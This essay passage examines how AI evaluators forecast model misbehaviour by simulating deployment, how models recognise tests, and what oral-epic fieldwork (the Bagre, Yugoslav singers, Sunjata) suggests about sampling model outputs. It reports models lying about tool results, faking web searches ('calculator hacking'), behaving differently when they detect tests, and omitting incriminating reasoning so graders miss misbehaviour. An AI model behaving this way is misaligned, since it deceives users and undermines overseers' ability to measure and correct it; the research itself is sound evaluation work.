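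A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the new reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The share of replies that the grader flags in each category is the forecast for that category. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real replies and compare the results with the forecasts.

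The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and froze revised forecasts on 20 April 2026. They didn't look at the production measurements until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the revised forecasts, but those forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

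### How accurate the forecasts were

When the rate of disallowed content in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. For smaller changes the simulation had no advantage, as it was correct in 8 of 14 cases and the prompts in 9 of 14.

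Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. In "calculator hacking", the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
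| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it was no better overall across the 20 categories than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 categories, and the test of average accuracy gave $p = 0.66$, meaning that if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur 66% of the time.

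That test scored a forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the observed count. For $K$ flagged replies out of $N$, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Errors in common categories dominate this score. The simulation does better on average if we leave out fabricated facts, but the old rates do better by a much wider margin if we leave out lying about tools instead. Twenty categories from one release are too few to determine which method is better.

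Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than a prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the changes a developer most needs to foresee, but looking only at these categories favors the simulation, because a prediction of no change is off by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change this much.

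The headline accuracy figures also need a baseline. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are always much more common than others, so even an older model's rates correlate well with a newer model's. Based on the published rates, the correlation with GPT-5.4's actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

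The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than challenging prompts do is somewhat stronger. Simulation was closer in 6 of 9 categories ($p = 0.047$). However, the researchers corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this result as confirmatory.

### Why calculator hacking was 21 times too low

The largest error was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. Too small a sample can't explain this, because 100,000 replies would have contained about 35 cases instead of about two if the simulation had matched real use. More replies from the same simulation would have given a more precise estimate of the simulation's rate, not the rate in real use.

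To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Let $r$ be its real rate, $r_{\text{own}}$ its rate when it replays its own conversations, and $r_{\text{old}}$ its rate when it replays those of GPT-5.2. The error of the forecast is then a product:

$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r}$$

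The ratio $r_{\text{old}}/r_{\text{own}}$ shows the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. The ratio $r_{\text{own}}/r$ shows the effect of differences between the simulated environment and the real product. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

With a perfect test environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have lowered the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed.

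OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2 times for GPT-5.5, mostly consistent with sampling noise. This is a clear improvement, but OpenAI measured it by replaying a deployment that had already happened. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

Tools cause a more basic problem because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and the original files and services may since have changed or disappeared. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tool results, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

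They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge was given a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases when the simulator lacked the extra information and in 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences, and simulated sessions can look realistic without showing misbehaviour at the right rate. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were close to its real ones, which is more direct evidence.

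OpenAI has continued to use the method for coding agents. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. If the grader relied on that reasoning, some of the drop may be due to misbehaviour it failed to detect.

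### What the simulation leaves out

The ChatGPT sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive requests, so rates in the excluded traffic could be quite different.

The simulation also generates only one reply. In real use, a bad reply can change what the user writes next and lead to more bad replies. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but they may not have covered conversations in which harm builds up slowly.

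A forecast can match the outcome even if the labels are wrong. The same grader labels the outputs for both, so if it misses half of all violations before and after the release, the forecast can look perfect while both measured rates are half the true rates. Preparing the data can also cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may have produced false flags for fabricated facts. It also says that its forecasts of disallowed content describe the model alone, so OpenAI expects lower rates in the product, which has other safeguards.

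OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Importance sampling might help with such failures, but not if they depend on a tool or feature that no old conversation contains.

The researchers also search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined. An automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. They take this as evidence that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. Only one case supports that assumption. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit of simulated replies would have found it before the release.

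### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

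A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In it, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Estimates this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't detect a doubling. WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the production rate, although the conversations predate that model by more than a year.

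WildChat's main weakness is its mix of prompts. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agents and tools as for the rest. These six are among the eight misalignment categories, for which they report an average error of only a factor of 3.6, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. A few extreme errors may account for much of the 37-fold difference. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside researcher would have to, raised the average error from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

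They also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The choice of prompts may therefore affect how models rank less than it affects their rates of flagged replies. But scores from both methods followed a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates may explain some of the agreement.

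### When a model recognises a test

Test prompts can be unrepresentative because they look like tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of the prompts it doesn't classify as tests and on none of the prompts it does. If it classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests, its rate of misbehavior is 0.02% in the test and 1.9% in use. Sampling more outputs from the same test prompts would make the estimate of the 0.02% rate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1.9%.

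Williams and colleagues measured how readily GPT-5.2 recognises different prompts as tests. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from real use or from a test. Other graders checked the model's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or score it, and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

| Source of conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
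|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Simulated conversations are much closer to real ones than the tests are, but they still differ. Out of roughly 300,000 conversations of each kind, about 54 real ones and 21 simulated ones mentioned an alignment test. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant attributes the gap to tool errors and other unexpected events, which make models suspicious and are less common in a simulation without simulated tools.

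A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about whether it is being tested. The detector identified every SWE-bench task as a test, largely from obvious features of the format, but the model's reasoning on those tasks never mentioned an alignment test.

Recognition matters most when it changes what the model does. The graders rated the influence of metagaming on each decision from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.05 in the simulated conversations. Most of this gap comes from how often metagaming occurred. Assuming conversations without it scored zero, its average influence when it occurred was about 82 in the scheming tests and 66 in the simulated conversations. However, the ratings are based only on the model's reasoning, and as with the blackmail traces, a stated reason may have had no effect on the decision.

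Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, also write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced behaviour-based alignment evaluations. In earlier work, OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that the model may also have become better at recognising tests, so the rate in use might have fallen by less.

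### When the distribution changes over time

Even a test that uses the right prompts can give outdated results. In OpenAI's data, the median category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this, and chance probably explains more. If the weekly figures for GPT-5.2 come from its 200,000 conversations, each week has about 27,000, and a behaviour with a rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear only about three times in a week. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which should reduce errors from changes in users' prompts.

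A distribution might also change when the prompt and model stay the same. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one multiple-choice physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They collected 6,930 answers at temperature 1 and scored each from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.63, with no overall upward or downward trend.

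They then searched for repeating cycles and found six that passed their significance threshold, with periods from about 9 hours to a week. They attribute 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to these cycles, and calculate that the combined cycles could move the score by 0.139 from lowest point to highest. A possible cause is that providers switch to methods that use less computation when their servers are busy, but the study didn't test this.

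The published figures suggest that the cycles may be much weaker than reported, or may not exist. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent draws from an unchanging distribution would have a standard deviation of $0.26/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.082. The reported spectrum implies that the averages had a standard deviation of 0.083, so random sampling would account for nearly all of their variation. The analysis also tested about 88 frequencies, each at a 5% threshold, so about four would pass by chance even if there were no cycles. There was no peak at 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff explain by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends.

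If a model's success rate varies over time, drawing more outputs on one occasion doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by that variation, just as rerunning one prompt doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between prompts. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time by day and 70% by night. An evaluator who draws 10,000 outputs in one afternoon will get a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 61%, which excludes the true average of 65%.

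Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the draws evenly over at least a full week. This lets the evaluator sample every part of a repeating cycle. However, the evaluator has to draw a new sample after a lasting change, such as a new system prompt or a new group of users.

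## What did fieldwork on oral recitation find about single recorded versions?

Before portable tape recorders, ethnographers usually got the text of a long oral work by having a performer dictate it, away from the audience and slowly enough to write down. That normally produced one version, which scholars tended to treat as the work itself. Later fieldworkers recorded some of these works again and saw how much the earlier text had depended on one performer and one occasion. The anthropologist Jack Goody did this with a text he had published himself.

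### How Goody recorded the Bagre

The LoDagaa, who usually call themselves Dagara, live in north-western Ghana. They use the name "Bagre" for both a secret association and the long recitation that new members hear during their initiation. Most men and women join, partly for protection against illness and misfortune. Senior men recite the text and the novices repeat it, according to Christine Oppong's review of Goody's first book on the Bagre. The recitation has two parts. The White Bagre goes through the ceremonies in order and describes the troubles that led people to hold them. The Black Bagre is more speculative and tells how people came into the world and learned to live in it.

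According to *The Third Bagre* (Goody and Gandah, 2002), Benima Dagarti dictated both parts of the Bagre to Goody in 1949, outside the ritual. Writing them down took about ten days, and translating and annotating them took many years. The result was published in 1972 as *The Myth of the Bagre*.

In 1970 Goody went back with Kum Gandah, a teacher and politician from Birifu, the settlement where he had recorded the first version. It was the wrong season for the ceremonies, so Gandah persuaded his lineage and a few other relatives to perform outside the chief's house. Goody wasn't a member of the association and couldn't come close, so he ran the tape recorder from a nearby hut. The performance included a Funeral Bagre, which members should recite only when one of them has died. Some members had misgivings, and people later blamed misfortunes on the event. This second version, published in 1981,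 records a continuous performance, but the performance took place only because the researchers had asked for it.

The 2002 volume contains the only recordings from actual ceremonies. Lentz (2019), in *Class and Power in a Stateless Society*, writes that Gandah smuggled a tape recorder into the room where members recite the Bagre. The table gives the lengths of four versions in lines, which are short rhythmic phrases with one or two strong stresses.

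| Version | How Goody and Gandah obtained it | White Bagre | Black Bagre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Birifu) | Dictation by Benima Dagarti | 6,133 | 5,515 |
| Second (Birifu) | Tape of the performance that Gandah arranged | 3,940 | 5,764 |
| Gomble, on the edge of Birifu | Tape from a ceremony | 1,204 | 2,781 |
| Biro, next to Gomble | Tape from a ceremony | none | 1,646 |

The White Bagre from Gomble is only a fifth as long as the one Dagarti dictated. The comparison can't show whether dictation caused the difference, because the reciter, the setting and the date also changed. Dictation could have lengthened the text, since a man who talks to a scribe for ten days has time to elaborate and no audience to tire. But the Black Bagre was slightly longer in the taped performance of 1970 than in the dictated text.

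The cleanest comparison is between the two shortest texts, both recited by the headman of Biro. The researchers taped him reciting the Black Bagre at Gomble and again at Biro a few days later. The second recitation was 41% shorter. Differences between reciters, generations or recording methods can't explain that gap, but one pair of recordings doesn't show whether such a large difference was typical of him.

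### What changed and what stayed the same

The versions differ most strikingly in where human skills come from. In the version Dagarti dictated, people learn to live in the world mainly from the "beings of the wild", fairy-like creatures who act as God's intermediaries but also try to lead people away from him. One of the first two men visits Heaven, where God shows him the creation of a child. In the 1970 version, God and these beings matter little, and people work out most things for themselves. In the Gomble version, the first man and woman are shivering in the rain and call on God, who comes down with a small hoe and some axes. The man then builds a house.

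Scholars with only one of these texts could reach clear but different conclusions about LoDagaa belief, depending on which one they had. Goody admits that the God who comes down to help was unexpected, because he and others had written about a creator who withdraws from the world.

The headman's two recitations are much more alike. Both begin with an invocation, and then people climb to the roof and look at the stars, which include the star of God, the axe and the cock. At Gomble he also named the stones of a chief's granary, and at Biro he named the head blacksmith instead. He named different forefathers too. Judging by Goody's account, the large changes in outlook occur between reciters, while the same man's versions differ mainly in length and detail.

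The version from Lawra, a town about ten miles from Birifu, is the most unusual. It contains a very short White Bagre, almost no Black Bagre, and a legend of 3,724 lines about how an ancestor named Kontol left home to look for farmland and settled near Lawra. Goody found no parallel to this legend in Birifu. He concludes that it had in effect replaced the Black Bagre, but he also attributes the lack of a Black Bagre partly to equipment failure. The legend is therefore good evidence that the Lawra recitation had material of its own, but the lack of a Black Bagre is much weaker evidence that the recitation differed from those in Birifu.

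The order of the ceremonies described in the White Bagre varies less, because one ceremony leads to the next and if someone makes a mistake, others soon correct it. But the Whitening Ceremony comes after the ceremonies of Beans and of the Bean Flower in the first version, and before them in the second. Some themes also recur in several versions of the Black Bagre, such as a male rain that fertilises the female earth, and people who at first don't know how to find food or shelter.

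Some of the differences between the 1949 text and the later ones may reflect changes in LoDagaa society. Lentz, who began fieldwork in the area in 1987, criticises Goody for paying little attention to the effects of colonial rule, labour migration and the Catholic mission, which had been active in the region since 1929. The idea of a God who intervenes in person might come partly from Christian teaching, or simply from the headman of Biro. Deciding between these explanations would require recordings of several reciters from each period.

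### Did people regard the versions as the same?

Goody and Gandah report that local people see all of this as the same Bagre, even the very different recitation at Lawra, and that members from one settlement may attend performances in another as full members. They seem to be judging the rite as a whole. Their view doesn't show that anyone had compared the texts and found them equivalent, and comparing them would have been difficult without recordings.

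The headman's invocations suggest that reciters also have an idea of a better version. In them, he greets the forefathers who used to recite the Bagre and left behind only "children" who fumble with it and can't know it all. Nobody can consult what the forefathers said, so a reciter who believes that a correct version once existed can't check his own against it.

According to Goody, nobody expects exact repetition. In *Memory in Oral Tradition*, Goody, Fara and Patterson (1998) describe every performance as partly a creative act and argue that verbatim memory is more typical of societies with writing, where people can check a recitation against a text. Many people who couldn't describe a long series of rites from beginning to end can still take part in it, because each act reminds them of the next and people help each other remember.

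*The Art of Mythical Composition and Narration* (2012), a study of the White Bagre based on many years of observation, puts more weight on accuracy. It describes how cultures without writing use secret societies to preserve authoritative versions, and examines what a reciter must do to avoid errors and deviations. It also presents several different versions. The two views are compatible if listeners accept some changes and object to others. For example, they might let a reciter leave out half the stars but object if a ceremony is in the wrong place.

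### How Goody came to see his first version

Oppong quotes Goody as saying, when *The Myth of the Bagre* appeared, that it was the only extensive text of its kind from Africa and that its publication provided "a base for the examination of the intellectual processes of these societies". Goody was therefore treating one man's dictation as evidence of how a whole society thinks.

By 2002 Goody had rejected that approach. In *The Third Bagre* he argues that no single recitation can be the key to a culture, and he criticises the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss for using South American myths in this way. He points out that he might easily have met a different reciter first and published a very different text. In remarks that Keith Hart quotes, he calls his version "chance" and says that with enough time, money and energy he could have written down a hundred others.

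The printed version had acquired an authority that no recitation had. Some university-educated LoDagaa took it for the real Bagre, partly because it came from old men they had never known. Goody had to explain that it was only one of many versions. Readers who knew the ceremonies mainly from the book had no other version to compare it with.

He also warns against solving the problem by combining versions. An ethnographer who collects statements about God from recitations, songs and interviews can assemble them into a consistent system of belief that perhaps nobody holds. He thinks anthropologists put together the famous "myth" of the Dogon of Mali in this way, from many conversations, and that it had never existed as a recitation. If one version has God provide tools and another has people invent them, a merged text in which God provides half of the tools would represent neither.

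Goody goes further and claims that long recitations in oral societies must vary. His recordings can't establish this, because they come from one region and one kind of recitation. Fieldwork elsewhere supports part of the claim and contradicts part of it.

### What Yugoslav singers meant by "word for word"

The most influential account of how performers produce long oral poems began with the study of Homer. *Composition* (Finnegan, 2025) explains that the American classicist Milman Parry noticed how often the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* reuse the same phrases. About a third of their lines occur more than once. Many of the phrases fit a particular part of the line. In Greek, for example, "Achilles, son of Peleus" exactly fills the second part. Parry called such a phrase a formula, and argued that a poet with a large stock of them could build correct lines quickly without having memorised the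 poem.

In the 1930s Parry and his student Albert Lord tested this idea in Yugoslavia, where singers still performed long heroic songs. They found that the singers built their lines from formulas and their stories from larger units called themes. A theme is a stock scene, such as a council or the arming of a hero, which a singer can keep short or extend with descriptions of horses, clothes and weapons. A singer who knows the plot and has enough themes and formulas can compose the song while performing it.

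Some singers, however, told Parry and Lord that they could repeat a song they had heard "word for word, and line for line". In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Lord compared one such singer's version with that of the man he had learned it from, and found the same story in clearly different wording. Lord didn't think the singer was lying. Someone who has never seen a song in writing may have no fixed idea of what counts as a word or a line, so the phrase may just be a way to stress that the two songs are alike.

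Lord also describes an experiment with Avdo Međedović, the most gifted singer he and Parry met. Parry had Avdo listen while another man, Mumin Vlahovljak, performed a song Avdo didn't know. Mumin's version had 2,294 lines. Avdo then sang the song himself, and his version had 6,313. He kept the story and added ornament and detail throughout.

The experiment shows how much a song can expand when it passes from one singer to another. But Avdo was exceptional, and he knew that Parry was comparing him with Mumin. The experiment also doesn't measure how much one singer varies from day to day. Finnegan gives an example of variation within the repertoire of one singer, Mrs Brown of Falkland, whose Scottish ballad texts collectors treated as classics. Her 1783 and 1800 versions of *The Lass of Roch Royal* differ too much to be attempts at exact reproduction.

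Performances also vary with the audience. Finnegan quotes a nineteenth-century description of Kirghiz minstrels in Central Asia, who praised the families of rich listeners when any were present and mocked the rich when the audience was poor. A collector who recorded one of these performances would have recorded praise or mockery chosen for that audience along with the epic. Dictation removes that influence, but also the applause that, according to the same description, spurred the minstrel on.

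Goody and colleagues object that Yugoslav singers, like the performers of most epics, lived in a society with writing, so evidence from them may not apply to purely oral cultures. The objection is reasonable, but the presence of writing makes the amount of variation more surprising. If writing encourages exact repetition, as Goody believes, songs in a partly literate country should have varied less than the Bagre. Avdo's version suggests that having books nearby isn't enough to keep a song's text from changing.

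### A more stable epic at Kela

In much of West Africa, specialist performers called griots recite the epic of Sunjata, the legendary founder of the medieval empire of Mali. The Diabate griots of Kela, a village in Mali, have a particularly prestigious version. Jansen argues in *The Sunjata Epic* that this version is a highly standardised text that its owners reproduce with care, although scholars have often described griots' versions as products of individual creativity.

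They have strong reasons to do so. Every seven years the Diabate recite the epic through the night in a sacred hut in the nearby town of Kangaba, and the next day young men lift a new roof onto it. People believe the men can lift the roof only because of the power of the griots' words. The older Diabate men own the text as a group. Young children in Kela know many of the praise-lines, but only a few senior men have the right to speak about the epic in public.

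Jansen's best evidence comes from a recording he made in 1992. In *An Ethnography of the Epic of Sunjata in Kela*, he describes asking Lansine Diabate, the griot responsible for the ceremonial recitation, to tell the stories that his predecessor, Kanku Madi, had told on a 1979 recording. Lansine began at the same point and covered the same themes in the same order for almost three hours. His style was completely different, and he often differed in details, such as descriptions of characters. The next morning, Lansine checked the cassettes and declared that every word was true.

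This match is much closer than the match between any two Birifu recordings by different reciters, but the test made a close match likely. Jansen had asked for the same stories, and Lansine had taken part in the 1979 recording as the man who answers "yes" after the narrator's phrases. He also knew that Jansen was recording him. A better test would compare performances by griots who had no particular earlier version in mind.

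Later that year, Lansine started a new recording by covering Sunjata's return from exile and the great battle against his enemy Sumaoro in about one minute, and then told other stories at length. When Jansen asked for more about the battle in the same session, Lansine spoke about it for roughly half an hour. The epic would seem extremely variable if measured by length, but a list of its main episodes would change little.

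Jansen concludes that a griot may start and stop in different places and skip themes, but can't freely mix them. Performances for local audiences are less complete than the printed versions. In one that lasted several hours, Lansine dealt mainly with Sunjata's exile, because he developed it in detail and paused for songs. Listeners already know the story and care more about how the griot tells it. The long, continuous epic in a book is partly a product of the recording session, where a researcher wanted the whole story and nobody interrupted.

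The ceremonial recitation remains unknown to outsiders, because the Diabate forbid recording and keep strangers away from the hut. Solange de Ganay published what she presented as the stories recited at the 1954 ceremony. Jansen describes how her assistants, who came from another region, made the recording while she was absent. They stood at a distance and probably whispered the text into the microphone themselves. Other informants then adapted it over the following decades. The published text runs to a few dozen pages and mixes the epic with stories from the Koran, Genesis and Dogon mythology. Comparison with a second recording would have quickly exposed such a text, but the ban on recording prevented that comparison.

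In 1997 Jansen attended a rehearsal and recognised almost everything Lansine said from earlier conversations and recordings. Jansen had to describe the rehearsal from memory, so his account is better evidence for a stable set of stories and stock phrases than for a fixed wording.

### Formulas in a memorised text

Parry's theory encouraged scholars to treat frequent formulas as a sign that a performer was composing on the spot. John D. Smith tested this with the epic of Pabuji, a long sung narrative from western India. According to Lord's *Perspectives on Recent Work on the Oral Traditional Formula* (1986), Smith compared passages from four versions to find out whether singers had memorised the text. Smith concluded in *The Singer or the Song?* (1977) that they had, although the text was full of formulas.

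Comparing versions can show whether singers memorised a passage, which counting formulas in one version can't. Suppose three formulas would fit equally well at one point in a line. If four singers chose independently, all four would pick the same formula about once in 27 times. The odds of them agreeing at three such points in a row would be about 1 in 20,000, so if they do, it is much more likely that they learned that wording. This calculation assumes that singers have no shared preference. If everyone in a region favours the same formula, they could agree often without having memorised the passage, so unusual phrases are better evidence than common ones.

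Lord distinguished between memorising a fixed text and remembering well-made phrases and lines, which a singer may reuse in much the same form without trying to reproduce a whole song. Both can produce identical passages, but a memorised text should also agree across performances in the unremarkable lines between the famous ones. Smith's result shows that a long, formulaic oral epic can be largely fixed, which contradicts Goody's claim that such works have to vary. It doesn't refute Lord's account of the Yugoslav songs, whose recordings differ much more.

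### What keeps variation within limits

Lord called traditional songs multiform, meaning that a song exists as a family of tellings, none of which is the original, so a difference between versions isn't necessarily a mistake. Some differences are mistakes, and Finnegan accepts that singers forget phrases and fill the gaps as best they can. But faulty memory can't easily explain why the same person's versions differ after a short interval, or why Avdo's version was so much richer than the one he had just heard.

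How much a song varies can depend on the work it accompanies and on the singer. In the Texas prison work songs Finnegan describes, men cutting down a tree together have to swing their axes in time, so the song leaves little room for invention beyond inserting names into set lines. Picking cotton needs less coordination, so the leader can develop a solo. Among Luo lament singers in East Africa, some adapt a set structure by adding the dead person's relatives, while the most gifted create something much more individual, especially when they are moved.

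Ownership can also restrict variation. Somali reciters often name a poem's composer before reciting it, and Lord cites research that found Somali poetry to be completely oral and completely memorised. These poems aren't long narratives, which presumably makes them easier to learn exactly. Finnegan expects stricter memorisation in religious ritual than in light topical songs. That fits Kela, but the Bagre belongs to a secret religious rite and varies a great deal, so a sacred setting doesn't guarantee a fixed text.

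Memory aids may fix the order of a story without fixing its words. Goody and colleagues describe birchbark scrolls on which the Ojibway of Canada drew the stages of a hero's journey or a clan's migration. The drawings showed what happened along the way, but no two interpreters explained them in quite the same way, even if they had learned from the same teacher at the same time.

Goody and the anthropologist Pascal Boyer disagree about whether something deeper keeps versions similar. Boyer argues that people use mental templates to rebuild what they hear, so different retellings tend to come out alike. Goody doubts this for the Bagre. He compares its versions to a chain rather than to variations around a permanent core, because even the account of who created human culture can change.

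These two patterns can look the same over a short period. Suppose a recitation has ten episodes, and each generation replaces one of them at random. A teacher's version and his pupil's share 90% of their episodes, but after twenty generations only about 12% of the original episodes remain. Now suppose four episodes can never change, and each generation replaces one of the other six at random. The teacher's and pupil's versions still share 90% of their episodes, but after twenty generations about 42% of the original episodes remain. A fieldworker who recorded only a teacher and his pupil couldn't tell which pattern applied.

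Goody's recordings cover about thirty years, which isn't long enough to settle this. His comparison between Birifu and Lawra is more useful, because he believes the two versions split from a common ancestor long ago. They share most of the ceremonies but very little of the story, which suggests that the rite has something like a stable core and that the Black Bagre may not.

Researchers therefore have to measure the stability of recitation separately for each tradition and each feature. Repeated recordings of one reciter show how much his recitation changes from day to day, while recordings of several reciters from the same place and period show how much it depends on the person. The recording method and setting should stay the same, so that the effects of dictation and audience aren't confused with these differences. The two recitations by the headman of Biro are the only pair in Goody's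 account of the Bagre that comes close to repeated recordings of one reciter. No such comparison is possible for the recitation in the hut at Kangaba as long as the Diabate forbid recording.

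## What does that fieldwork suggest about sampling a language model?

Several writers have compared language models with the Yugoslav singers whom Parry and Lord studied, mostly looking at how each composes a text. Evaluators need to know what they can infer from one text about the others that the same source could have produced, but these writers hardly discuss that.

### What the published comparisons claim

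Benzon (2022), in *GPT-3, the phrasal lexicon, Parry/Lord, and the Homeric epics*, made an early version of this comparison. He starts from Joseph Becker's idea that people speak largely by stitching together ready-made phrases, and likens this to both the singers' formulas and the output of text generators. He also says that two copies of a written text count as the same only if their words match, while two tellings of an oral text count as the same if they share characters and actions. This description of oral texts fits the Yugoslav songs fairly well but is too strong for the Bagre, where even the account of who taught people their skills changes between tellings.

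*An Annotated Reading of 'The Singer of Tales' in the LLM Era* (Varshney, 2025) sets passages from Lord's book beside remarks on language models. Varshney likens a young singer's years of listening to data collection, his practice with formulas to pre-training, and his first performances for an audience to fine-tuning. A prompt gives different responses on different models, or on different runs of the same model. Varshney compares this to conceptual art, in which an artist supplies instructions and other people carry them out, and on that view each result is the story.

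This makes every completion genuine, including those that aren't typical. In the earlier example, the harmful text D comes from the model just as the helpful answer A does, although A is 700 times as common.

Farrell (2025) argues in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* that a model resembles the tradition that singers draw on, or the tales themselves, rather than a singer. He writes that neither an epic nor a model is a fixed text and, following Lord, that a telling can't be a variant if there is no original. He credits the comparison partly to Cosma Shalizi, who describes generative AI as "mechanized/prosthetic tradition" in the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026).

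An evaluator can't work out how much a model's outputs vary by analogy with oral poetry. If a model is like a whole tradition, its completions might vary as much as recordings of many different singers, and one completion would be very weak evidence of its output distribution. But a model that answers "Marcus" in 100 runs out of 100 varies less than any singer Lord described. The evaluator can't infer variation from the presence of formulas either, since the epic of Pabuji is full of them and its singers have largely memorised it.

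The lessons and the design below are inferences from the fieldwork, not published findings. None of these writers uses the fieldwork to work out how to sample models.

### Lessons that carry over

One record can't show which of its parts are stable. In *The Singer of Tales*, Lord describes a song by Đemail Zogić in which a young hero has no armour, so his mother borrows some from his uncle. Later in the song, people recognise him by armour he won in single combat. Zogić repeated this contradiction when he sang the song again seventeen years later, though from the first performance alone it would look like a slip made under pressure.

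An odd detail in a completion could likewise be a rare accident or something the model writes nearly every time. An evaluator who notices one can draw three more completions. If all three contain the detail, then, at 95% confidence, it appears in more than 37% of the model's completions. The original completion doesn't count because the evaluator singled it out for that detail.

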